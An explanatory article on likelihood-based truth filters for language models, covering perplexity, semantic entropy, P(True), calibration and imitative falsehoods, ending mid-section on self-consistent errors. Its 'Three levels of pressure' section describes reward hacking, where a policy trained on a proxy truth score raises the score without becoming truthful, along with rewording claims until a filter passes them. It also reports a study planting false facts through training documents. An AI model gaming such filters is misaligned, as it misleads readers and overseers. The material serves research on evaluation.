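# Can a likelihood-based truth filter be fooled by text that is fluent, typical and false?

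## What is a likelihood-based truth filter?

A likelihood-based truth filter accepts or rejects a statement according to the probability a language model assigns to it, or how consistently the model repeats it. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. These models write fluent sentences that are sometimes false, which researchers call hallucination, and checking every sentence against a reliable source is slow and often impossible. The filter uses the model's probabilities instead, which are easy to obtain for anyone who can run the model. These probabilities might partly reflect which statements are true, because the model's training text covers a good part of what people have written.

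An evaluator is anything that scores text for truthfulness, such as a formula, a model, a fact-checking system or a person. A truth filter is an evaluator with a threshold. A likelihood score is one computed from the probabilities a language model gives to a text or to its possible answers. The worry about such scores is that a model learns what people tend to write, and people write plenty of false things in familiar words.

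### From tokens to perplexity

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To score a text that already exists, one runs the model along it and notes the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The product of these numbers is the probability of the whole text:

P(text) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × …

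If each word in "Cats chase mice" were one token, the model might give "Cats" a probability of 0.08 as the opening word, "chase" 0.2 after "Cats", and "mice" 0.5 after "Cats chase". The probability of the text would then be 0.08 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.008. Such products become unmanageably small for longer texts, so practitioners add logarithms instead. The natural logarithms here are −2.526, −1.609 and −0.693, and their sum, −4.828, is the log-probability of the text.

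That sum tends to be lower for longer text, so a long true sentence can score far below a short false one. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that the probability of a sequence shrinks exponentially as tokens are added. The usual remedy is length normalisation, which divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. Here that gives −4.828 / 3 = −1.609. Farquhar and colleagues use length normalisation and note that it has some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

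Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which makes it easier to interpret than the average itself. In this case it is e^1.609 = 5. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard interpretation, which is that at a perplexity of k the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among k equally likely options. The lowest possible value is 1, for a text that the model predicted with certainty. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) traces the measure to Jelinek and colleagues in 1977. People normally use it to evaluate language models rather than claims.

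If "mice" in "Cats chase mice" is changed to "buses", and the model gives "buses" a probability of 0.004 after "Cats chase", the perplexity of the new sentence is 25. A cut-off at 10 would sort these two sentences correctly. But "Felines pursue mice", with probabilities of 0.0008, 0.02 and 0.5, has a perplexity of 50, so it scores worse than "Cats chase buses" even though it means nearly the same as "Cats chase mice". *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the general problem similarly, noting that many word sequences express one meaning, so token probabilities mix variation in wording with uncertainty about the content. Most of the later scores are attempts to separate the two.

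One model can score text that another model wrote. Some commercial systems do not expose their probabilities, so a separate open model can score their text instead. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, warn that the score then reflects the second model's uncertainty, which may differ from the first model's if the two differ in knowledge or style.

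### Perplexity as a fact-checker, 2020 and 2021

The filter's direct ancestor dates from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when false claims were spreading faster than people could label them. *Misinformation Has High Perplexity* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2020) proposed that a false claim pairs its subject with words that rarely accompany that subject in truthful text, so a model given truthful text should assign the claim a low probability. In the paper's example, the model assigned a probability of 0.7 to "information" as the next word after "5G communication transmits", and 0.0002 to "COVID-19".

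For each claim, the researchers pulled the ten best-matching sentences from trusted documents. These were scholarly articles for the scientific claims and material gathered by journalists at the fact-checking site PolitiFact for the political ones. They threw out quotations from social media posts and from the person who had made the claim, then kept the top three remaining sentences. They trained GPT-2, a small model with 117 million parameters that predated the pandemic, on all the evidence sentences together, without showing it the claims or their labels. They then computed the perplexity of each claim and called the claim false if its perplexity was above a threshold. They chose the threshold by cross-validation, setting it on one part of the claims and testing it on the rest, and it fell between 15 and 24.

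The method labelled 75.4% of 142 scientific claims and 74.4% of 340 political claims correctly. Most of the claims were false (101 of the scientific and 263 of the political), so a program that always answered "false" would have scored 71.1% and 77.4%. The method could still distinguish true claims from false ones to some extent. On macro-F1, a measure that gives true and false claims equal weight, it scored 69.8% and 58.8%, while always answering "false" would score about 42% and 44%.

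In one error that the researchers describe, a true but oddly worded political claim about a health insurer received an extremely high perplexity. In another, the method misjudged the false claim that ibuprofen worsens COVID-19 symptoms, for which the best evidence was a sentence saying that no current evidence indicated this. A sentence that denies a claim contains most of the claim's words, so reading it can make the false claim more predictable.

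A year later, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2021) simplified the procedure in *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity*. Instead of retraining the model, they placed the evidence before the claim and computed perplexity over the claim's tokens only, so the evidence affected the probabilities but was not counted in the average. They used 2, 10 or 50 labelled claims to set the threshold, without updating the model. The paper's best-known figures come from a preliminary check on claims without evidence, in which "Washing hands prevents the spread of diseases" had a perplexity of 96.74 and "All dogs speak English fluently" had one of 328.23.

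That pair is weak evidence because the two sentences differ in subject and wording as well as in truth. A better comparison in the same small table is with the false twin "Washing hands helps the spread of diseases", which scored 201.10. But the true claim that Beyoncé is among the world's most famous singers scored 23.03, about a quarter of the score for the true claim about washing hands, so familiarity affects the score at least as much as truth does.

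The main experiments used three sets of claims. The third, FEVER, consists of statements that its makers wrote by altering Wikipedia sentences, and the version used here was half true and half false. The results below are for the largest GPT-2 with 50 labelled claims.

| Test set | Always the commoner answer | Perplexity with evidence | Perplexity without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific COVID-19 claims (172) | 58.7% | 78.2% | 73.4% |
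| Social and political COVID-19 claims (340) | 77.4% | 72.8% | 72.0% |
| FEVER (6,666) | 50.0% | 73.7% | 56.7% |

The last row is the most informative because its false statements had the same form as the true ones. There, perplexity alone did little better than chance, and nearly all of the useful signal came from the evidence. Perplexity did fairly well without evidence on the scientific claims, perhaps because myths about bleach and 5G already read strangely. Negation again caused trouble. When Lee and colleagues added a negated version of every scientific claim, the accuracy of the smallest GPT-2 with two labelled examples fell from 66.8% to 53.0%.

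### The scores that replaced it

Researchers no longer treat a claim's perplexity under GPT-2 as a serious fact-checker on its own, though they still use perplexity as a baseline and as a component of newer scores. Later methods examine several possible answers, prompt the model to judge the claim, or compare two probabilities of the same claim.

Agreement among samples is the simplest of them. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) turned this variation into a test, on the reasoning that samples should agree more about facts the model has learned well than about details it has invented. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) describes one version. The experimenter generates a base answer at temperature zero, where the model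 always takes the most probable token, and then draws several more at a high temperature, which gives less probable tokens a better chance of being picked. The score measures how surprising the base answer's words are given the sampled answers. It is calculated as 1 minus the exponential of their average log-probability, which equals 1 minus the inverse of the perplexity. A base answer with perplexity 5 under the samples therefore scores 0.8, and one that the samples predict perfectly scores 0. A cruder variant uses the share of samples that mean the same as the base answer. More samples improve the test, with diminishing returns.

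Counting matching words still confuses phrasing with meaning. Semantic entropy deals with this by sorting the answers into groups before it measures anything. In the procedure of Farquhar and colleagues, one proceeds as follows:

1. Sample several answers to a question; they use ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together. A second language model makes these judgements.
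3. Add up the model's probabilities for the answers in each group, and rescale so that the group totals p₁, p₂, … sum to 1. Where probabilities are unavailable, use the share of samples in each group.
4. Compute the entropy, H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ.

In an example from Pesaranghader and Li, four answers out of five say that a bank's profit rose and one contradicts them, so H = −(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) ≈ 0.50. If all five agree, H = 0. H reaches its maximum, log 5 ≈ 1.61, when all five answers have different meanings. *HalluScan* (2026) divides H by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1.

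Farquhar and colleagues' method aims to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model given identical instructions to name the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. An answer that is wrong in the same way every time has an entropy of zero, and they say their method does not cover such errors.

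Semantic entropy starts from questions, so a filter for statements needs one more step. Farquhar and colleagues had a model split biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims and, for each claim, write questions that it would answer. They sampled three new answers to each question, computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim, and averaged the results across the claim's questions.

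P(True) instead asks the model to judge whether an answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled an answer, then showed the model the question, the answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". The score is the probability the model gives to the "True" option, so it is still a likelihood score, but of a verdict on the answer rather than of the answer's wording. With their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, answers that scored above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than answers in general. Without worked examples in the prompt, the scores clustered near 0.5 and meant little as probabilities. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them helped on short-answer questions. A normalised variant divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False",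 so that any probability given to other words doesn't affect the score.

The closest modern relative of the 2020 idea goes back to scoring the claim itself, but does so twice. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, compute the likelihood of a claim after a preamble that announces a factual statement and again after one that announces a non-factual statement. They then subtract:

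evidence = log q(claim | factual) − log q(claim | non-factual)

Rare words or clumsy grammar lower both terms, so much of their effect cancels in the subtraction. Suppose the average log-probability per token is −2.0 after the factual preamble and −2.3 after the other. The difference, 0.3, is the evidence for truth. If true and false claims are equally common beforehand, the logistic function converts it to a probability of about 0.57 that the statement is true. Averaged over eight languages, the two likelihoods used separately ranked statements with AUROCs (a measure explained below) of 0.60 and 0.63, while the contrast between them reached 0.69.

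### From a score to a filter

Any of these scores becomes a filter once someone picks a cut-off. According to *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025), detectors based on uncertainty or agreement usually measure that quantity and flag the output when it crosses an empirically chosen threshold. Perplexity and semantic entropy filters accept low values, while P(True) filters accept high ones. Flipping the sign of the first two scores makes every filter accept values above its threshold.

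A false pass is a false statement that the filter accepts. The opposite mistake is to reject a true statement, and moving the threshold trades one for the other. In 2020, Lee and colleagues described this as a choice of strictness, in which lowering the perplexity limit let fewer false statements through but rejected more true ones. They considered false passes more dangerous. A threshold can eliminate both mistakes only if every true statement scores better than every false one.

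AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how far a score is from that ideal. It is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct answer. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table in the 2021 perplexity paper lists three false claims, with scores of 201.10, 328.23 and 826.70, and three true ones, with scores of 23.03, 43.92 and 96.74. Every false claim scores higher than every true one, so the AUROC on these hand-picked sentences is 1. Srey and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.72 for perplexity on roughly 6,000 English statements, using models from 2025 and 2026.

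| Score | Farquhar and colleagues, 30 pairings of task and model | Huang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Srey and colleagues, English statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | – | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Entropy over exact wordings | 0.69 | – | – | – |
| Semantic entropy | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.75 | – |
| P(True) | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| P(True), normalised | – | – | – | 0.74 |
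| Contrast of two preambles | – | – | – | 0.78 |

The figures in the middle columns come from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RePPL*, who used the older scores as baselines for their own method. The best score differs between columns. Semantic entropy led clearly in the work of Farquhar and colleagues, but it tied with plain perplexity on one of the newer models and lost to it on the other. The studies used different models, questions and rules for marking answers wrong. Huang and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination when an automatic measure rated its similarity to the reference answer too low. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, compared 21 scores on trivia, school mathematics and programming. Two scores based on agreement among samples did best overall, though how well any score worked depended on the task and on how the model generated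 its answers. The table supports a rough estimate that these scores rank an error below a correct answer in about seven to eight pairs out of ten.

Users of a filter often want to know what a particular score means, which AUROC doesn't measure. A detector could score every true statement 0.52 and every false one 0.51 and still rank them perfectly. A detector is calibrated if statements given probability p turn out true in a fraction p of cases. Calibration depends on the mixture of material as well as on the score. When Srey and colleagues varied the share of false claims from 10% to 90% without supplying that share to the formula, its average calibration error rose from about 0.1 to 0.4 at the extremes, although changing the share should not affect how the formula ranks true and false claims.

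### Three levels of pressure

Every AUROC in the table was measured on ordinary outputs, meaning model answers or dataset statements that nobody wrote or selected with the score in mind. The false passes among them are accidents, and a test on similar material can estimate how often they happen.

A likelihood-based truth filter is less reliable when text has been selected to pass it. A system might generate many answers and keep the one that scores best, or a writer might reword a claim until the filter accepts it. The model stays the same, but the text that reaches the reader now comes from the top of the score's range, which favors unusually plausible falsehoods. For example, if a filter wrongly accepts 5% of false statements and someone submits 20 different ones, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, provided the filter's mistakes are independent.

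Training a model on the score puts the most pressure on the filter. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is the policy, a rule for producing outputs, and training makes outputs with a high reward more probable. Nobody can compute truthfulness directly for most statements, so trainers use a proxy reward, a signal that stands in for the quality they want. The proxy could be a likelihood score or a majority-vote reward, which favours answers that match the model's own most common answer. Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises the proxy without improving the real quality, or while harming it. A common restraint is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the average of log(policy probability / reference probability), where the reference is usually the model before training and β sets the strength of the restraint. A text that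 is 20 times as probable under the policy as under the reference contributes log 20, about 3, to the second average. The penalty keeps the policy from drifting into gibberish that happens to score well. But because it measures distance from the reference model rather than from the truth, it is very small for a familiar falsehood that was already likely under the reference.

Training can also change the score itself. If the score is based on the probabilities of the model being trained, each update changes both the text and how it is scored. Kadavath and colleagues saw a mild form of this in 2022, in models trained with reinforcement learning to be more helpful and harmless. The training had concentrated the models' predictions on well-rewarded behaviour and left their probabilities badly calibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5 corrected most of the miscalibration on three tests, but the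 researchers cautioned that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

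## Why is likely text not the same as true text?

The best argument for a likelihood-based truth filter is that errors vary more than the truth does. A person has only one birthday, so, leap years aside, there are 364 ways to get the date wrong. People who know the date all write the same one, while people who guess or misremember write different ones. The true date should therefore be the most common one in a large body of text, even if much of what people write is wrong, and a model that has learned these frequencies should assign it the highest probability.

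Model outputs scatter in the same way. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, which is in autumn, and it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

Their paper also contains what is in effect a likelihood-based truth filter. It accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the smallest number of false answers available for any question. For birthdays that is 1/364, or about 0.27%. They imagine testing this filter on an equal mixture of true answers from the training text and false answers picked at random, and they prove that

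rate of false outputs ≥ 2 × (filter's error rate) − V/E − δ

where V is the largest number of valid answers to any question and δ measures miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues use the inequality to explain hallucination, since a model that cannot tell true answers from false ones must also produce false ones. But one can rearrange it into a point in the filter's favour:

filter's error rate ≤ ½ × (rate of false outputs + V/E + δ)

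For birthdays, V is 2 because both the correct date and "I don't know" count as valid. If a model gives false answers 10% of the time and δ is 0.01, the filter misjudges at most about 5.8% of the test answers.

The proof assumes that the training text contains no false statements. The test also picks its false answers uniformly, so every wrong birthday is equally likely. Together these assumptions exclude falsehoods that many people repeat. Kalai and colleagues list such errors separately, as "garbage in, garbage out", and don't analyze them formally.

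### Does the model prefer truth, or only agreement?

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested the idea that true statements agree with one another while errors vary. Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the experiment, while in another every error on a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

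A model that merely copied these frequencies would give half its probability to the correct solution. If it spread the other half evenly over N possible errors, each would get 0.5/N, so the correct solution would be more likely than any single error even though the model had no bias toward truth. Krestnikov therefore compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the possible errors.

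Measured this way, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability against random errors. Comparing it with only the one error in the training data would have given 77.6%. Against the consistent false rule, the correct solution received between 43.5% and 48.8% across four model sizes, and about half of the shortfall from 50% disappeared when Krestnikov compared solutions of equal length. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast, with 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and about 50% against the consistent rule. When the consistent falsehood made up 60% of the training examples, the model preferred it in 72% of pairs, rising to 90% when it made up 80% of the examples.

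One false rule, built differently from the others, was an exception. It corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, and the filter picked the correct solution 55.6% of the time. Krestnikov has no explanation for this and makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger. Still, the experiment suggests that most of the filter's advantage comes from disagreement among falsehoods and can vanish when the falsehoods agree.

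### Calibration over meanings

Calibration is the other reason to trust likelihood scores. It is common in base models, which have been pretrained (trained to predict a large body of text) but not trained further. Kalai and colleagues give a simple reason for it. If 70% of the text a model generates has a probability above some threshold, but only 60% of the training text does, the model could predict the training text better by scaling down the probabilities above the threshold. Pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. The gap between the two percentages, which they call δ (here 0.1), equals how steeply the training loss changes as the scaling begins. At a minimum of the loss this steepness is zero, so δ is zero too.

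That argument covers the probabilities of particular strings. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked whether it extends to meanings. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, as in semantic entropy. They took the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence and compared it with how often that group's answer was correct.

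They ran more than 650 such evaluations on trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones. The researchers propose that pretraining can correct a model's confidence in an answer only if the model can predict, before writing the first word, how often its answers will have each meaning. To test this, they trained small add-ons to make that prediction, and the models whose add-ons learned it more easily were also better calibrated.

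Reasoning step by step breaks the condition, because the model usually can't predict its final answer before working through the problem. Base models that reasoned this way on mathematics were underconfident. On the easier problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a smaller share of their answers than that accuracy would justify.

Later training tends to cause the opposite problem. Many of the chat versions that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were overconfident. Among three models they compared that descended from Mistral-7B, the base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version trained further on preferences between answers was badly calibrated. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes models overconfident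 in their wrong answers. They argue that training for accuracy and training for calibration change the model's parameters in conflicting directions, and propose doing the two separately. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes an additional reward to make agreement among samples track correctness again. According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), confidently wrong answers pass through the filters meant to catch them.

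A less calibrated model doesn't necessarily produce more falsehoods. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes later training as reducing hallucination but worsening calibration. The chat version of a model may therefore produce fewer falsehoods than the base version, but its probabilities may be less useful for filtering.

### What the probability of a text is made of

If each text makes one claim about one topic, its probability is a product of three others:

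P(text) = P(topic) × P(claim | topic) × P(wording | claim)

The first factor is how often people bring the topic up, the second is how often they make this claim about it, and the third is how often they phrase the claim this way. Truth can affect the product only through the second factor, to the extent that people make true claims more often than false ones. Asking a question fixes the topic, which removes most of the first factor, and grouping answers by meaning removes the third, but neither changes how often people make the claim.

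*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. "Computer" and "PC" can be the same answer, but each takes some of the probability that the other would have had, so a wrong answer with only one common name can be more likely than either. The true answer normally benefits because errors are spread over many different wrong answers, but here its own probability is spread over several wordings.

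Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. The answer is Canberra, though many people think it is Sydney. The table gives two invented sets of probabilities. In the left-hand column, people state the truth more often than the falsehood, but they phrase the truth in two ways.

| | Truth is more common | Falsehood is more common |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.20 | 0.15 |
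| "Sydney" | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Other cities | six at 0.05 each | one at 0.10 |
| Most likely wording | "Sydney" | "Sydney" |
| Most likely meaning | Canberra, 0.40 | Sydney, 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy | 1.63 | 0.90 |

A filter that accepts any wording with a probability above 0.25 accepts only "Sydney" in the left-hand column. Grouping the wordings by meaning fixes this. The probabilities of the two correct phrasings add up to 0.40, so a threshold of 0.35 accepts Canberra and rejects Sydney.

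*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a test for when wording can matter in a multiple-choice question. Splitting probability between wordings of the same answer cannot change the model's choice if the probability outside the listed wordings is smaller than the gap between the top two listed answers. If the listed answers are "Canberra" and "Sydney", the probability outside the list in the left-hand column is 0.5 and the gap is 0.1, so splitting can change the choice, and in this example it does.

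In the right-hand column, grouping by meaning doesn't help, because Sydney is both the most likely meaning and the most likely wording. Semantic entropy falls from 1.63 to 0.90 as the false answer becomes the most likely one, so a filter that accepts low values is more likely to accept the model's answer when it is wrong.

Holtzman and colleagues correct for an answer's general popularity by dividing its probability by how likely it was before the model saw the particular question. Suppose the model gives "Sydney" 0.15 and "Canberra" 0.05 for an unspecified question about Australian cities. In the left-hand column, the corrected scores are 2 for "Sydney" and 4 for "Canberra", so the right answer scores higher. In the right-hand column they are 4 and 3, so "Sydney" still scores higher. The correction removes the advantage Sydney gets from being a famous city, but not the connection that people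 who hold the misconception make between Sydney and this particular question.

Repetition can greatly change a model's answers. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on documents containing false facts. At the dose they label 1,000, the models gave the planted answer to a direct question between 95.8% and 100% of the time. The effect was much smaller in a card game where the right choice depended on the same facts. There, the models made the planted choice 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on matching true documents. For some facts, the models still answered the direct question correctly but their choices shifted towards the false answer, so direct questions didn't reveal all the damage.

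### Imitative falsehoods

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) were the first to show systematically, in *TruthfulQA*, that models reproduce popular falsehoods. They distinguished two reasons for a false answer. A model may have learned its training text too poorly, as when GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (it is 152,643). Or it may have learned the text well, and the false answer has a high likelihood on that text. They called answers of this second kind imitative falsehoods. A larger model should make fewer multiplication mistakes but produce more imitative falsehoods, because it predicts what people write more accurately.

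Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote the 817 questions in TruthfulQA so that some people would answer them falsely. The questions cover 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracy theories. They tested candidate questions on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They used that experience to write the other 380, which they did not test on the model. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "no comment" was truthful.

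The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt encouraging truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The model's answers were both true and informative 21% of the time, and the person's 87% of the time. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave a true but unhelpful answer about mirrors being glass, and the largest gave the answer that you would have seven years of bad luck.

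Lin and colleagues chose many of the questions because GPT-3 had failed them, so the 58% does not estimate how often GPT-3 told the truth in general. That selection could also have produced the trend with model size, if the questions had odd phrasing that confused large models. To check, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form, and larger models did better on these versions. Paraphrasing the original questions changed the scores little, which also suggests that the content caused the errors.

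The most direct evidence about filters comes from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. It computes the likelihood of each true and false reference answer separately, and a model's score is the share of the total that goes to true answers. This applies a likelihood score to material full of common misconceptions, and no model did significantly better than random guessing.

These results are now out of date. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) reported in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that the most capable models now usually score highest, and that the strongest one they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level. Even base models appeared to improve with size, but they scored well below chat models of similar general ability. Evans and colleagues attribute much of the difference to later training. In Arslan's *A Test for AI Deception*, which the consultancy AIMultiple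 updated in November 2025, GPT-3.5 scored 0.83, GPT-5 0.94 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Those scores are averages of ratings by five language models, so they are not comparable with the 58% and 94% from 2021. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Model Responses* (2026) used another method and gave DeepSeek-V3 an accuracy of 0.67, while DeepSeek-Chat scored 0.96 in Arslan's test. The benchmark is also old enough that its questions may have been in some models' training data, and *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) notes evidence of such contamination. TurnTrout's *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the old multiple-choice version without using the questions. Evans and colleagues replaced that version with pairs of answers similar in length and format.

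High scores on TruthfulQA show that modern chat models rarely repeat well-known myths when asked about them. The scores are weaker evidence about the probabilities a filter would use, particularly those of a base model. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo3 models saved at different points in pretraining. They showed each model obvious examples, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. They then compared the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false" for common misconceptions and for surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. More pretraining did not steadily improve the models' ability to tell what was true from what sounded true. They switched back and forth between following one and following the other, even though their performance on ordinary benchmarks was stable.

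### Why average calibration does not protect selected statements

A well-calibrated score may still be useless for telling true statements from false ones. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) gives the standard example of a forecaster who ignores the evidence and always reports the overall frequency. If half of all statements are true, a forecaster who gives every statement a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated.

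A more serious problem for filters is that calibration is an average over some body of material. Nakkiran and colleagues say that their theory applies to questions that resemble the pretraining text, and that they would not be surprised to find models miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a collection of misconceptions. Suppose 1,000 statements each have a score of 0.9 and 900 of them are true. The score is calibrated at that level, even if 80 of the 100 false statements are health myths. Anyone who uses the filter mainly on health advice will see an error rate much higher than 10%.

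Selecting statements by their scores makes this worse, because the highest scores are rare and contribute little to the average calibration error. Suppose a model scores 10,000 statements, and 9,900 of the scores are perfectly calibrated and below 0.95. The other 100 statements all score 0.99, but only half of them are true. The average calibration error is 1% × 0.49, or about 0.005, which would look excellent in a published table. But if a system generates many statements and keeps only those that score above 0.98, about half of the statements it keeps will be false.

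Even without a hidden group of popular falsehoods, choosing the top score favours statements whose scores are too high by accident. Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the average overestimate for the best of N items as

√(V(1 − λ)) × m

where V is the variance of the score's error, λ is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in quality, and m is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. Suppose the score estimates the log-odds that a statement is true, with V = 1 and λ = 0.5. For the best of 10 statements m is 1.54 and the overestimate is 1.09. For the best of 100, m is 2.51 and the overestimate is 1.77. If the winner appears to have a 90% chance of being true, subtracting the average overestimate leaves about 75% when there were 10 candidates and 60% when there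 were 100.

A threshold can have this effect on a single candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a system worse by an amount e, measured with a random error whose standard deviation is also e. If the developer accepts the change only when its measured effect is positive, the accepted measurements are too high by about 1.53e on average. Likewise, the bad statements that a filter accepts are mostly those it has misjudged by a wide margin.

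Perfect calibration at every score level would prevent the winner's curse, provided the candidates were independent draws from the population used to check the calibration. Real systems often break that condition by choosing among several answers to one question. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) measured the effect on filters for step-by-step reasoning. It set a threshold on ordinary outputs, aiming to keep the error rate among accepted outputs below a chosen limit, and then applied that threshold to outputs selected for their high scores. With the model Qwen3-4B, the error rate rose from 0.87 to 1.52 times the limit for a filter based on the model's internal states, and from 0.78 to 1.12 times the limit for one based on its confidence.

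These ratios cover only the minority of runs in which the filter accepted anything. Setting the threshold on outputs selected in the same way restored the statistical guarantee. But with best-of-32 selection, the filter then accepted an average of at most 0.5% of outputs in three of the four main settings.

### When a model's probabilities and internal states disagree

Besides using the probability of an answer, researchers can look for information about truth in a model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether a statement is true. If a probe correctly classifies false statements that the model gives a high probability, the model may contain information about truth that the likelihood score doesn't capture.

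*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In one example, the model gave a high probability to "yes" when asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer, while the probe rated "no" as more likely. The comparison used yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions with one right and one wrong answer (SciQ), and true and false factual claims (CREAK). The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each method.

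| Questions and model | Model's probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 |
| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| SciQ, GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CREAK, GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 |

The probes did better on every dataset, though on BoolQ the difference was about one point. Some earlier researchers had taken such gaps as a sign that models "lie" by giving high probability to statements they internally represent as false. Liu and colleagues counted how often the probe was confidently right while the model's probabilities were confidently wrong. This was rare except on CREAK, where the probes also made many errors.

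Most disagreements had other causes. Often the model gave a wrong answer a high probability while the probe's estimate was uncertain, which Liu and colleagues call confabulation. The probe's advantage in these cases came largely from better calibration on uncertain answers, rather than from more answers that were both confident and correct. In other cases the two methods did well on different questions. Averaging the two, with weights chosen on separate examples, beat the probe alone in four of the six comparisons. On SciQ with GPT-J, accuracy rose from 88.6% to 90.5%.

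The comparison also favours the probes, because they learned from many labelled examples, while the model's probabilities came from a single prompt with no examples. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on true question-and-answer pairs, its probabilities became more accurate than the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but remained 1.7 points less accurate on BoolQ. They suspect that better prompts would have changed the results substantially, especially on CREAK, where the original model's probabilities were barely more accurate than chance.

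## Which false statements pass when nobody is trying to fool the filter?

A language model sometimes gives the same wrong answer every time it is asked the same question, and a filter that relies on agreement between answers will accept it. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a self-consistent error and measure how common such errors are and how well existing detectors catch them.

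The researchers took a model's answer at temperature zero and, if it was wrong, sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer, and inconsistent if any differed. The questions came from SciQ, the science exam set, and TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. Llama-3.1-70B marked the answers, and a manual check of 300 verdicts found one mistake.

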